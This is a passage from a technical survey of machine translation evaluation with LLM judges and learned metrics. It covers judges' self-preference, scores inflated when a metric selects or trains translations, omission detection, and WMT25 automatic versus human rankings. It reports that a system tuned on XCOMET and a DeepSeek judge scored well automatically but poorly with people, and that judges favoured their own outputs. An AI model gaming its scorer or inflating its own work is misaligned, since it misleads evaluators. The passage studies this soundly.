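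| Who chose the translation | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (the model's default output) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge gave much higher scores to the translations it had chosen. The other judge's scores for them rose only slightly, while chrF and COMET scores fell. A second LLM judge is therefore not a fully independent check on the first. This test had no human ratings, but Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion relative to human scores when they used COMET to choose translations.

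MintAdjust is a proposed correction for the inflated scores that translations receive from a metric used to select them. It learns how that metric's score normally relates to the scores from other metrics, using translations that no metric has selected. For selected translations, it then predicts the score from those other metrics and ignores the inflated one. On WMT 2024 data, this ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. But the correction fails if the other metrics' scores are inflated too.

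A simpler approach is to use one metric only to select translations, as *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) does with CometKiwi. The paper reports results from five other metrics and, for English–Japanese, from human raters. One of the five, xCOMET, belongs to the same family as CometKiwi, so its scores deserve the least weight.

### Correcting ratings statistically

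Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, try to correct a judge's bias without human ratings. (They are not the group that studied error-free passages.) Their method starts from Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison, the winner's rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

where a win counts as 1 and K sets the size of the change. If two equally rated models meet and K is 32, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

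UDA uses a small neural network to adjust each rating change. The network receives numerical representations of both answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can learn to give less weight to a win for an answer that resembles the judge's. For example, it might lower K to 10 and count the win as only 0.7, so the winner gains 2 points. The network is trained to match the average rating from all the judges.

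Ten models were both evaluated and used as judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the network on 500 prompts and tested it on 100 new open-ended ones that people had also judged. They did not report that any of these prompts were translation tasks.

| Method | Spread between judges (Elo points) | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Elo, average for one judge | 194 | 0.65 |
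| UDA, average for one judge | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary Elo, averaged over all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

UDA makes a single judge much better, but averaging the ten judges works better still, so anyone who has already run the whole panel has little reason to use UDA. Agreement among judges can be a misleading goal. In the third row, without the judge's own answer, the judges agreed more with each other and less with people.

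With only ten models to rank, the correlations are imprecise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias shared by most of the judges, since it pulls every judge towards the average. Applying UDA to document translation would require each judge to translate every source text itself, and someone would need to test whether the network works on translations.

### Length ratios and their limits

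A check for omissions can start by comparing the word counts of the source and the translation, which takes almost no computation. The acceptable range for their ratio depends on the language pair, the kind of text and the unit counted. For instance, Chinese has no spaces between words, so a check on Chinese–English translation might divide the number of English words by the number of Chinese characters.

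Human translations of similar texts can supply the range. Suppose they average 0.65 English words per Chinese character, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A lower limit two standard deviations below the average would be 0.55. If the ratios follow a bell curve, that limit would flag about 2% of complete translations. But 0.55 is 15% below the average, so a translation with an otherwise average ratio could omit a paragraph or more of a long article without being flagged.

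Padding can hide an even larger gap. A translation that should have 1,000 words might leave out a 150-word paragraph but add 140 words of explanation and repetition elsewhere. It would then have 990 words, or 0.99 of the expected length. Checking each section separately would expose the gap if the padding were in a different section and the translation kept the section breaks.

### Matching sentences across a whole book

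The program SEGALE can show where text is missing from a translation. Wang and colleagues used it to align a Chinese novel with its translations. It uses an embedding model, which turns text into numerical vectors, to match source sentences with translated sentences of similar meaning. Several sentences on one side can match one on the other. An existing metric then scores the matched text.

The program applies a penalty for each sentence it leaves unmatched. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) explains that a high penalty forces unrelated sentences together, while a low one causes the program to miss good matches. For each document, Wang and colleagues start with a high penalty and lower it step by step. If the number of unmatched sentences suddenly jumps, the program returns to the previous penalty.

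They tested the method on WMT translations in three language directions:

| Change to the texts | Truly unmatched | Reported as unmatched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0.7% |
| Some neighbouring source sentences merged | 0% | 1.2% |
| Extra sentences in the translation | 10% | 11.2% |
| Sentences missing from the translation | 10% | 5.8% |

The method raises few false alarms on complete translations, even when the sentence boundaries differ. It is worse at detecting missing sentences, perhaps because the program can attach an untranslated sentence to its neighbour's translation. A whole missing paragraph should be harder to attach this way, but Wang and colleagues removed sentences at random and didn't test this.

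The method needs only a small embedding model and a metric, so it takes little enough compute to run on books. It may miss a phrase omitted from a sentence that still has a match. Wang and colleagues didn't test it on translations that move content to another part of the document.

### Matching words across a document

The method that Wastl and colleagues published in August 2026, CTFAlign, looks for gaps at the level of words. It works in four steps:

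1. An embedding model reads both documents and gives every token a vector that reflects its context.
2. The program compares every source token with every token in the translation and puts the similarities in a large table.
3. It divides the table into four blocks, keeps the blocks that match best and some of their neighbours, and discards the rest. It then halves the size of the blocks and repeats this until each block is a single pair of tokens.
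4. Each source token receives a score of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. A high score suggests that nothing in the translation corresponds to it.

The third step prevents a name on the first page from matching the same name on the last. It also lets the method follow a translation that expands one part and condenses another.

Wastl and colleagues tested the scores on translations from WMT 2024 in which professional annotators had marked omissions. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen omitted token scores higher than a randomly chosen translated one, so guessing gives 0.5:

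| Whole documents | Without narrowing the search | CTFAlign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English–German | 0.831 | 0.867 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.733 | 0.788 |

The baseline in this test is an earlier alignment method, not a language model. The study used GPT-5.4-mini only in the word-matching test described earlier, so it doesn't show whether an LLM judge would find more or fewer of the marked omissions.

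Omissions made up only 0.2% of the characters in one language pair of these translations and 1.1% in the other, so false alarms are a serious problem. An AUC of 0.867 roughly corresponds to catching 80% of omitted words and wrongly flagging 20% of the others. In a text of 10,000 words with 20 omitted, such a program would flag 16 of the omitted words and about 2,000 that were translated.

A single flagged word is therefore weak evidence of an omission, but a long run of flagged words is much stronger evidence, because scattered false alarms seldom fill a paragraph. Omissions are rare in the test data, so there are probably few such runs, and the AUC may understate how well the method would find a dropped passage.

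### What a reference adds

If a reference translation is available, the length check can compare two texts in the same language, so it needs no adjustment for differences in length between languages. A judge or metric can also check for missing content without matching it across languages.

In the test by Wang and colleagues, when sentences were missing, COMET's correlation with human scores was 0.349 with a reference and 0.330 without one. For MetricX, the figures were 0.327 and 0.285. The gains from adding a reference are modest because the alignment with the source had already exposed many of the omissions.

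Using references requires a professional translation of every document, and that translation may condense the source. A reference also doesn't remove self-preference. An LLM can still miss omissions when comparing two texts in the same language. GPT-4o missed most of the lines deleted from poems, even when given the originals.

### Comparing translations side by side

*JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) compares each new Japanese–English system with the same 20 anchor models. The benchmark has 70 texts, so a judge makes 1,400 comparisons per system, for about $7. The prompts average 2,626 tokens, which suggests that the source and each translation are several hundred tokens long.

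The Bradley–Terry model turns the wins into strengths. If two systems have strengths a and b, the first should win a fraction a ÷ (a + b) of their comparisons. A win over a strong anchor therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one. Because the anchors never change, a system's score doesn't depend on which other systems enter later.

A stable score can still be biased. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also one of the anchors, and Gemini models take the top four places for English to Japanese. Lin and Lensenmayer list self-preference as a limitation but don't measure it. However, human reviewers also preferred Gemini's translations in spot checks, and the judge ranked its own translations only tenth from Japanese to English. Lin and Lensenmayer suggest using an outside judge for Gemini systems.

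The order of each pair is randomized once, and the comparison isn't repeated in reverse order. The prompt lists eight criteria, including accuracy and natural expression, but its only rule about omissions is that an empty translation loses.

FiRE, the method by Gao and colleagues, needs three requests per pair of translations, one each for faithfulness, fluency and style, and shows why a translation won. With R1 as the judge, FiRE agreed with human preferences on 65.3% of English–Chinese pairs and 70.1% of Russian–Chinese pairs. When R1 gave a single overall verdict instead, it agreed on 64.3% and 66.7%.

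When Gao and colleagues swapped the order of the two English–Chinese translations, about a third of the verdicts on individual criteria changed across seven judges. R1's overall agreement with people hardly changed and was 65.9% in the reversed order. Running both orders helps only if the results are combined with care. Reconciling the two verdicts on each criterion before choosing an overall winner gave 65.9% agreement, while choosing a winner for each order and then looking for a consensus gave 54.1%.

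The method's voting rule can favor shortened translations. The translation that wins more criteria wins overall, and faithfulness takes priority only in a tie. A fluent translation that drops a paragraph could lose on faithfulness but win on fluency and style, and so win two to one. Completeness should therefore be a separate requirement that a translation must meet however well it does on fluency and style.

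### One procedure for a translated document

The following procedure combines the safeguards:

1. Choose three judges from different makers. None of the makers should have a system in the comparison, and none of the judges should have helped select the translations.
2. Compare each translation's length with the reference or with the usual range for the language pair.
3. Align the source and the translation sentence by sentence, even if the length looks normal, and list the source sentences without a match.
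4. For each of these, ask a judge whether the content appears between the translations of the neighbouring sentences. A bilingual reader then checks the sentences that the judge reports as missing.
5. Have all three judges mark errors one translated sentence at a time, using Focus Sentence Prompting. Add a major omission for every source sentence that the reader confirmed as missing.
6. Report the length ratio, the missing sentences and each judge's score next to the average.

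The fifth step needs the most requests, 150 per translation for a talk of 50 sentences. Nobody has tested the six steps together.

In the DeepSeek example, the first step rules out any DeepSeek judge because DeepSeek models produced both translations. GPT, Claude and Gemini models would qualify.

With a lower limit of 0.8 times the reference length (704 words), the second step passes V3 and flags R1, which is 179 words short.

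The result of the third step depends on how R1 shortened the talk. By the earlier estimate, concise wording does not explain about 90 to 240 of the missing words, or 10 to 27% of the talk. If R1 dropped whole sentences, many of them should appear as unmatched. If it merged and condensed them, most source sentences might still have a match, and the low length ratio would be the main warning. The bilingual reader would then have to compare the middle of the talk with the source.

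The published scores allow a rough version of the fifth step, assuming that R1's 8.5 describes only the text it kept and that missing text scores 0, as Wang and colleagues do with COMET. R1's score then falls to 7.6 if 10% of the talk is missing and to 6.2 if 27% is missing. V3 scored 8, so R1 stays ahead only if less than 6% is missing. The same deduction would apply to V3, whose middle section is also shorter than the reference's, so both translations need the full check.

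## Effects on system rankings and on models tuned with a judge

WMT, the yearly machine translation competition that supplied many of the test texts in earlier experiments, ranked its 2025 entries twice. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) used automatic scores, including scores from two LLM judges. The official ranking, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), used human judgments for the systems that annotators assessed. Some systems moved ten places or more between the two rankings.

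### How the automatic ranking worked

For most language pairs, the ranking combined five scores:

- GPT-4.1 and Command A, a model from Cohere, acted as judges and scored translations from 0 to 100 without a reference.
- Two learned metrics, MetricX-24 and XCOMET, used a reference.
- CometKiwi, also a learned metric, did not.

The organisers averaged each metric's scores for a system and put the five averages on a common scale:

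scaled score = (system's score − median system's score) ÷ (best system's score − score at the 25th percentile)

Dividing by the full range instead would let one very bad system shrink the differences between the good ones. The five scaled scores counted equally, so the judges had two fifths of the weight. A final step rescaled the results so that the best system scored 1 and the worst system's score equaled the number of systems.

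GPT-4.1, Command A and a version of Command A tuned for translation were also among the competing systems. Kocmi and colleagues don't list self-preference as a limitation. Their main worry was that some teams had trained systems on the same metrics, or used them to choose among drafts, which inflates the scores. They also warn that the metrics score one paragraph at a time and so can't measure coherence across a document.

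For the same reason, the ranking shows little about dropped passages. The metrics scored segments of about 100 words, and every entry had to keep the paragraph breaks of the source. When a language model run by the organisers did not keep the breaks, the organisers had it translate paragraph by paragraph. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents, DeepSeek-V3 57% and Llama-3.1-8B 27%.

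### What changed when people did the scoring

Annotators marked errors and then gave each segment a score from 0 to 100, except in two language pairs that used MQM. The table gives some of the largest changes in rank among the 18 machine systems that people assessed in each translation direction. Systems in neighbouring places often don't differ significantly.

| Direction | System | Automatic place | Human place |
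| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 |
| English–Japanese | In2x | 2 | 12 |
| English–Japanese | Mistral-Medium | 10 | 3 |
| English–Chinese | Claude 4 | 12 | 3 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 12 (tied) |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 10 | 1 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 2 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, ranked first in the automatic evaluation for 15 of the 16 translation directions that also had human evaluation. Human evaluators gave it the best score of any machine system in only one of them, English–Korean. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the rankings differed because its developers had trained it to score well on a larger version of XCOMET and with a DeepSeek-V3 judge.

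The separate scores for English–Czech show which metrics put it first:

| Who scored | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to 0 is better) | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| XCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Command A | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| Human annotators | 87.1 | 88.7 |

In this direction, all three learned metrics wrongly rank Shy first. Both LLM judges rank the annotators' preferred system first, though Command A does so by only 0.1 points.

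The judges also did better than the learned metrics on Egyptian Arabic, where many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect. Annotators gave Shy 3.2 points and GPT-4.1 77.0. The learned metrics ranked Shy first or joint first, while both judges ranked it seventh. GPT-4.1's top five were the five machine systems that people rated highest. The judges' prompt named the target language, which probably helped. Even so, GPT-4.1 gave Shy 75.0 points and its own translations 84.1, a gap of 9 points compared with 74 in the annotators' scores.

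### Little sign of self-preference

Because GPT-4.1 and Command A judged each other's translations, the formula that subtracts the human gap from the judge's gap applies here too:

| Direction | Who scored | GPT-4.1's translations | Command A's translations | GPT-4.1's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Czech | GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 | 7.2 |
| English–Czech | Command A | 84.2 | 78.2 | 6.0 |
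| English–Czech | Human annotators | 80.8 | 76.4 | 4.4 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 4.1 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 78.4 | 75.8 | 2.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Human annotators | 77.0 | 74.0 | 3.0 |

GPT-4.1's self-preference was 2.8 points for Czech and 1.1 for Arabic. Command A's was −1.6 and 0.4, so it slightly underrated its own Czech translations. These effects are small, and the estimates are rough because people scored only about half of the texts, and the findings list a single annotator for English–Czech and three for Arabic.

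Rankings can wrongly suggest self-preference. When GPT-4.1 judged English–Czech translations, it ranked itself second, while people ranked it sixth among the machine systems. But Command A, an outside judge, ranked GPT-4.1 first, so the overrating more likely comes from a preference the two judges share or from errors that both miss.

### Systems that nobody checked, and the change in 2026

The automatic ranking also decided which systems people would assess. The organisers chose the eight highest-ranked systems that met limits on size and openness, then filled the remaining places from the top of the list. The other systems, including 25 of the 43 in English–Japanese, kept their automatic rank as the official result. Another 15 language pairs had no human evaluation. An error in the automatic scores could therefore exclude a good system from human evaluation, the only test that would have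 corrected the error.

For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, with no preliminary automatic ranking. It also planned contrastive evaluation, in which annotators see competing translations together. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the released data.

A separate task on automatic evaluation still included LLM judges. *Pterodactyl* (2026), an entry built on GPT-5.4, warns that its developers had tuned it on ratings from the older, non-contrastive procedure, so how well it would agree with the new ratings was unknown. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists that task's findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". If that holds for whole documents, it will be easier to find a capable judge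 that is unrelated to the systems being compared.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), another entry, ranked the WMT26 systems automatically. Translations that people made by correcting a draft came out best, with an average rank of 1.3, while those that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The evaluator may be rewarding polish, as its developers suggest, or machine wording that survived the corrections. The human scores are still needed because automatic scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

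### Choosing the best of several drafts

A preference too small to matter in a ranking can still decide which draft a reader gets. Suppose a model drops a paragraph in one draft out of ten, and its drafts are otherwise equally good. A judge picks the draft with the highest score. The table shows how many of the chosen translations lack a paragraph, depending on how the judge treats the gap:

| Drafts per text | Scores it half a point higher | Ignores it | Scores it half a point lower |
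| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 57% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 32 | 97% | 10% | almost 0% |

In the second column, a shortened draft wins whenever there is at least one among the eight, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Real drafts differ in quality, so half a point wouldn't decide every choice, and the increase would be smaller but still present. The same arithmetic applies to a turn of phrase that the judge happens to score higher.

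*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* tested this kind of selection on translations between English and Japanese, with up to 32 drafts per text. Most texts were short, averaging 138 tokens. The best learned metric for choosing drafts was a version of CometKiwi that processes a document in overlapping or adjoining windows. Using it raised scores on BLEURT, a reference-based metric, by 2.00 points with two drafts and 5.09 with 32. Using an LLM judge, Gemma 3 27B giving a single score, raised them by 1.63 and 4.30. For the longest texts, between 512 and 1,024 source tokens, the gains with 32 drafts shrank to 2.34 points for the CometKiwi version and 1.40 for Gemma.

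It is unclear how much of this improvement is real, because the study has no human evaluation and the best selector depended on how the results were scored. CometKiwi ranked first under COMET, a related metric, while the Gemma judge ranked first under GPT-4.1-mini. BLEURT and COMET also process only the first 512 tokens, so they could fail to detect an omission near the end of a long text.

The same Gemma model did worse when it listed errors instead of giving one score. It might mark a single major error in a nonsensical translation but more errors in a flawed, readable one. Similarly, MQM deducts few points for a missing passage because it counts as one error. Adding a category for critical errors, worth 100 points each, helped, but the method still generally did poorly.

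Wu and colleagues used selection for their WMT26 entry. Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a text eight times, improving on the previous attempt each time, and Gemini-3.5-Flash compared the drafts in pairs. To check the judge, they gave it eight translations of each paragraph-length text from WMT25 and counted how often it picked the one people had scored highest:

| Who chose | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
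| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | about 12.5% | about 12.5% |
| Best learned metric | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 20.2% | 36.0% |

The judge was clearly better than the metrics for Russian but only barely better for Chinese, where 2 points amount to four texts. It ordered the full set of eight better than the metrics in both directions. But the check used translations from the previous year's systems. In the actual entry, Gemini-3.5-Flash had to choose between its own best draft and GPT-5.4's, and Wu and colleagues didn't test whether it chose fairly.

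### Training on a judge's scores

Reinforcement learning builds this selection into the model. In the method used for Shy-hunyuan-MT, the model writes several translations of a text, a metric or judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce translations like those that scored above the group's average. After many rounds, the model produces whatever the scorer overrates even when it writes only one translation.

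Shy's results fit this account but don't prove it, and they can't show what the DeepSeek judge contributed, because the training combined it with XCOMET. Kocmi and colleagues saw similar falls in the human ranking for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose drafts. But Algharb, which also used metrics to choose among drafts, rose from fourth place to first in English–Chinese and from seventh to second in English–Japanese. Shy remained the best of the smaller open systems in ten language pairs, so training on scores may well have improved it, though by less than the scores suggested.

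### Asking a model to improve its own translation

In self-refinement, a model revises its own translation, often several times. Wenda Xu and colleagues reported in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) that self-refinement made outputs more fluent but also increased the models' bias toward their own work over successive rounds. They tested GPT-4, Gemini and four other models on short texts, in translation and two other tasks. When a model scores its own revisions, the scores may therefore keep rising after the translations have stopped improving.

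Tan and colleagues also tested refinement in their May 2026 study of literary translation. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of the nine models tested was a Claude model. The most reliable method was to translate up to about 2,000 words in one pass and then revise segment by segment. With this method, GPT-4o's score was 2.5 points higher after the first revision but only 1.9 points higher after the fourth.

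Most of the gain was in fluency. These are the changes in score for DeepSeek-V3, where the overall score isn't an average of the other three:

| Instruction | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improve the translation | +3.6 | −0.2 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Correct accuracy errors | +2.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Rewrite without seeing the source | −0.8 | −3.8 | +2.0 | +0.9 |

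Human evaluators confirmed the pattern. When they compared translations before and after revision, 98% of their preferences on fluency were for the revised version, but their preferences on faithfulness to the source were much more divided.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the models rewrite a text toward wording to which they assign high probability, rather than targeting its errors. Revising segment by segment typically changed 25 to 40% of the words. A judge from the same model family as the reviser could score the revised text higher simply because it also assigns that wording high probability.

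A reviser can also smooth over an omission, and the judge used by Tan and colleagues would miss this because it used Focus Sentence Prompting. They therefore report d-BLEU as well as the length ratio. d-BLEU compares a whole document with a reference and penalises a translation that is too short. If a translation as long as its reference lost a tenth of its text, the length penalty alone would lower a d-BLEU score of 38 to about 34.

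The score did not drop that much when models translated 2,000 words at once instead of one segment at a time. It rose for five models and fell for four, by one point at most. GPT-4o had the largest fall, from 38.2 to 37.2, while the judge's score for it rose from 81.1 to 86.4. A large loss of content is therefore unlikely, but a model could easily drop a sentence or two without changing the score by more than this.

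### The case for using judges anyway

LLM judges often agree with people better than other automatic metrics do. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had native speakers rate 160 translations in each of five languages, mostly single sentences translated by Google's Gemma models. Scores from Gemini-3-Flash correlated with the speakers' ratings at 0.73 to 0.87, compared with 0.27 to 0.62 for COMET and chrF++. Merx and colleagues put the usual correlation between two human annotators at 0.48.

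A judge's correlation with human ratings depends on how much the translations differ in quality. A judge that can tell a failed translation from a good one will correlate well with people, even if it can't separate two good ones. Like the test on the Sanskrit verses, a test on Gemma translations alone can't show whether a judge favors its own model family.

Human scores are slow to collect, too. In English–Chinese at WMT25, annotators spent an average of 96 seconds on each of 7,524 segments, or about 200 hours in total. When different annotators scored the same segments, their scores correlated at only 0.23, compared with 0.36 for English–Russian and 0.69 for English–Icelandic. A judge can't closely match human scores that don't agree with each other, so some disagreements between judges and annotators must come from the annotators' errors.

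The organisers found such errors when a researcher re-examined the English–Serbian annotations. Annotators had left words that don't exist in Serbian unmarked and had marked correct passages as wrong. Some had also penalised whole segments for being in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, giving them scores from 10 to 90. When the researcher rescored 40 of the documents, Claude 4 and an online translation service came out notably lower than in the official evaluation, level with a system that had ranked far below them.
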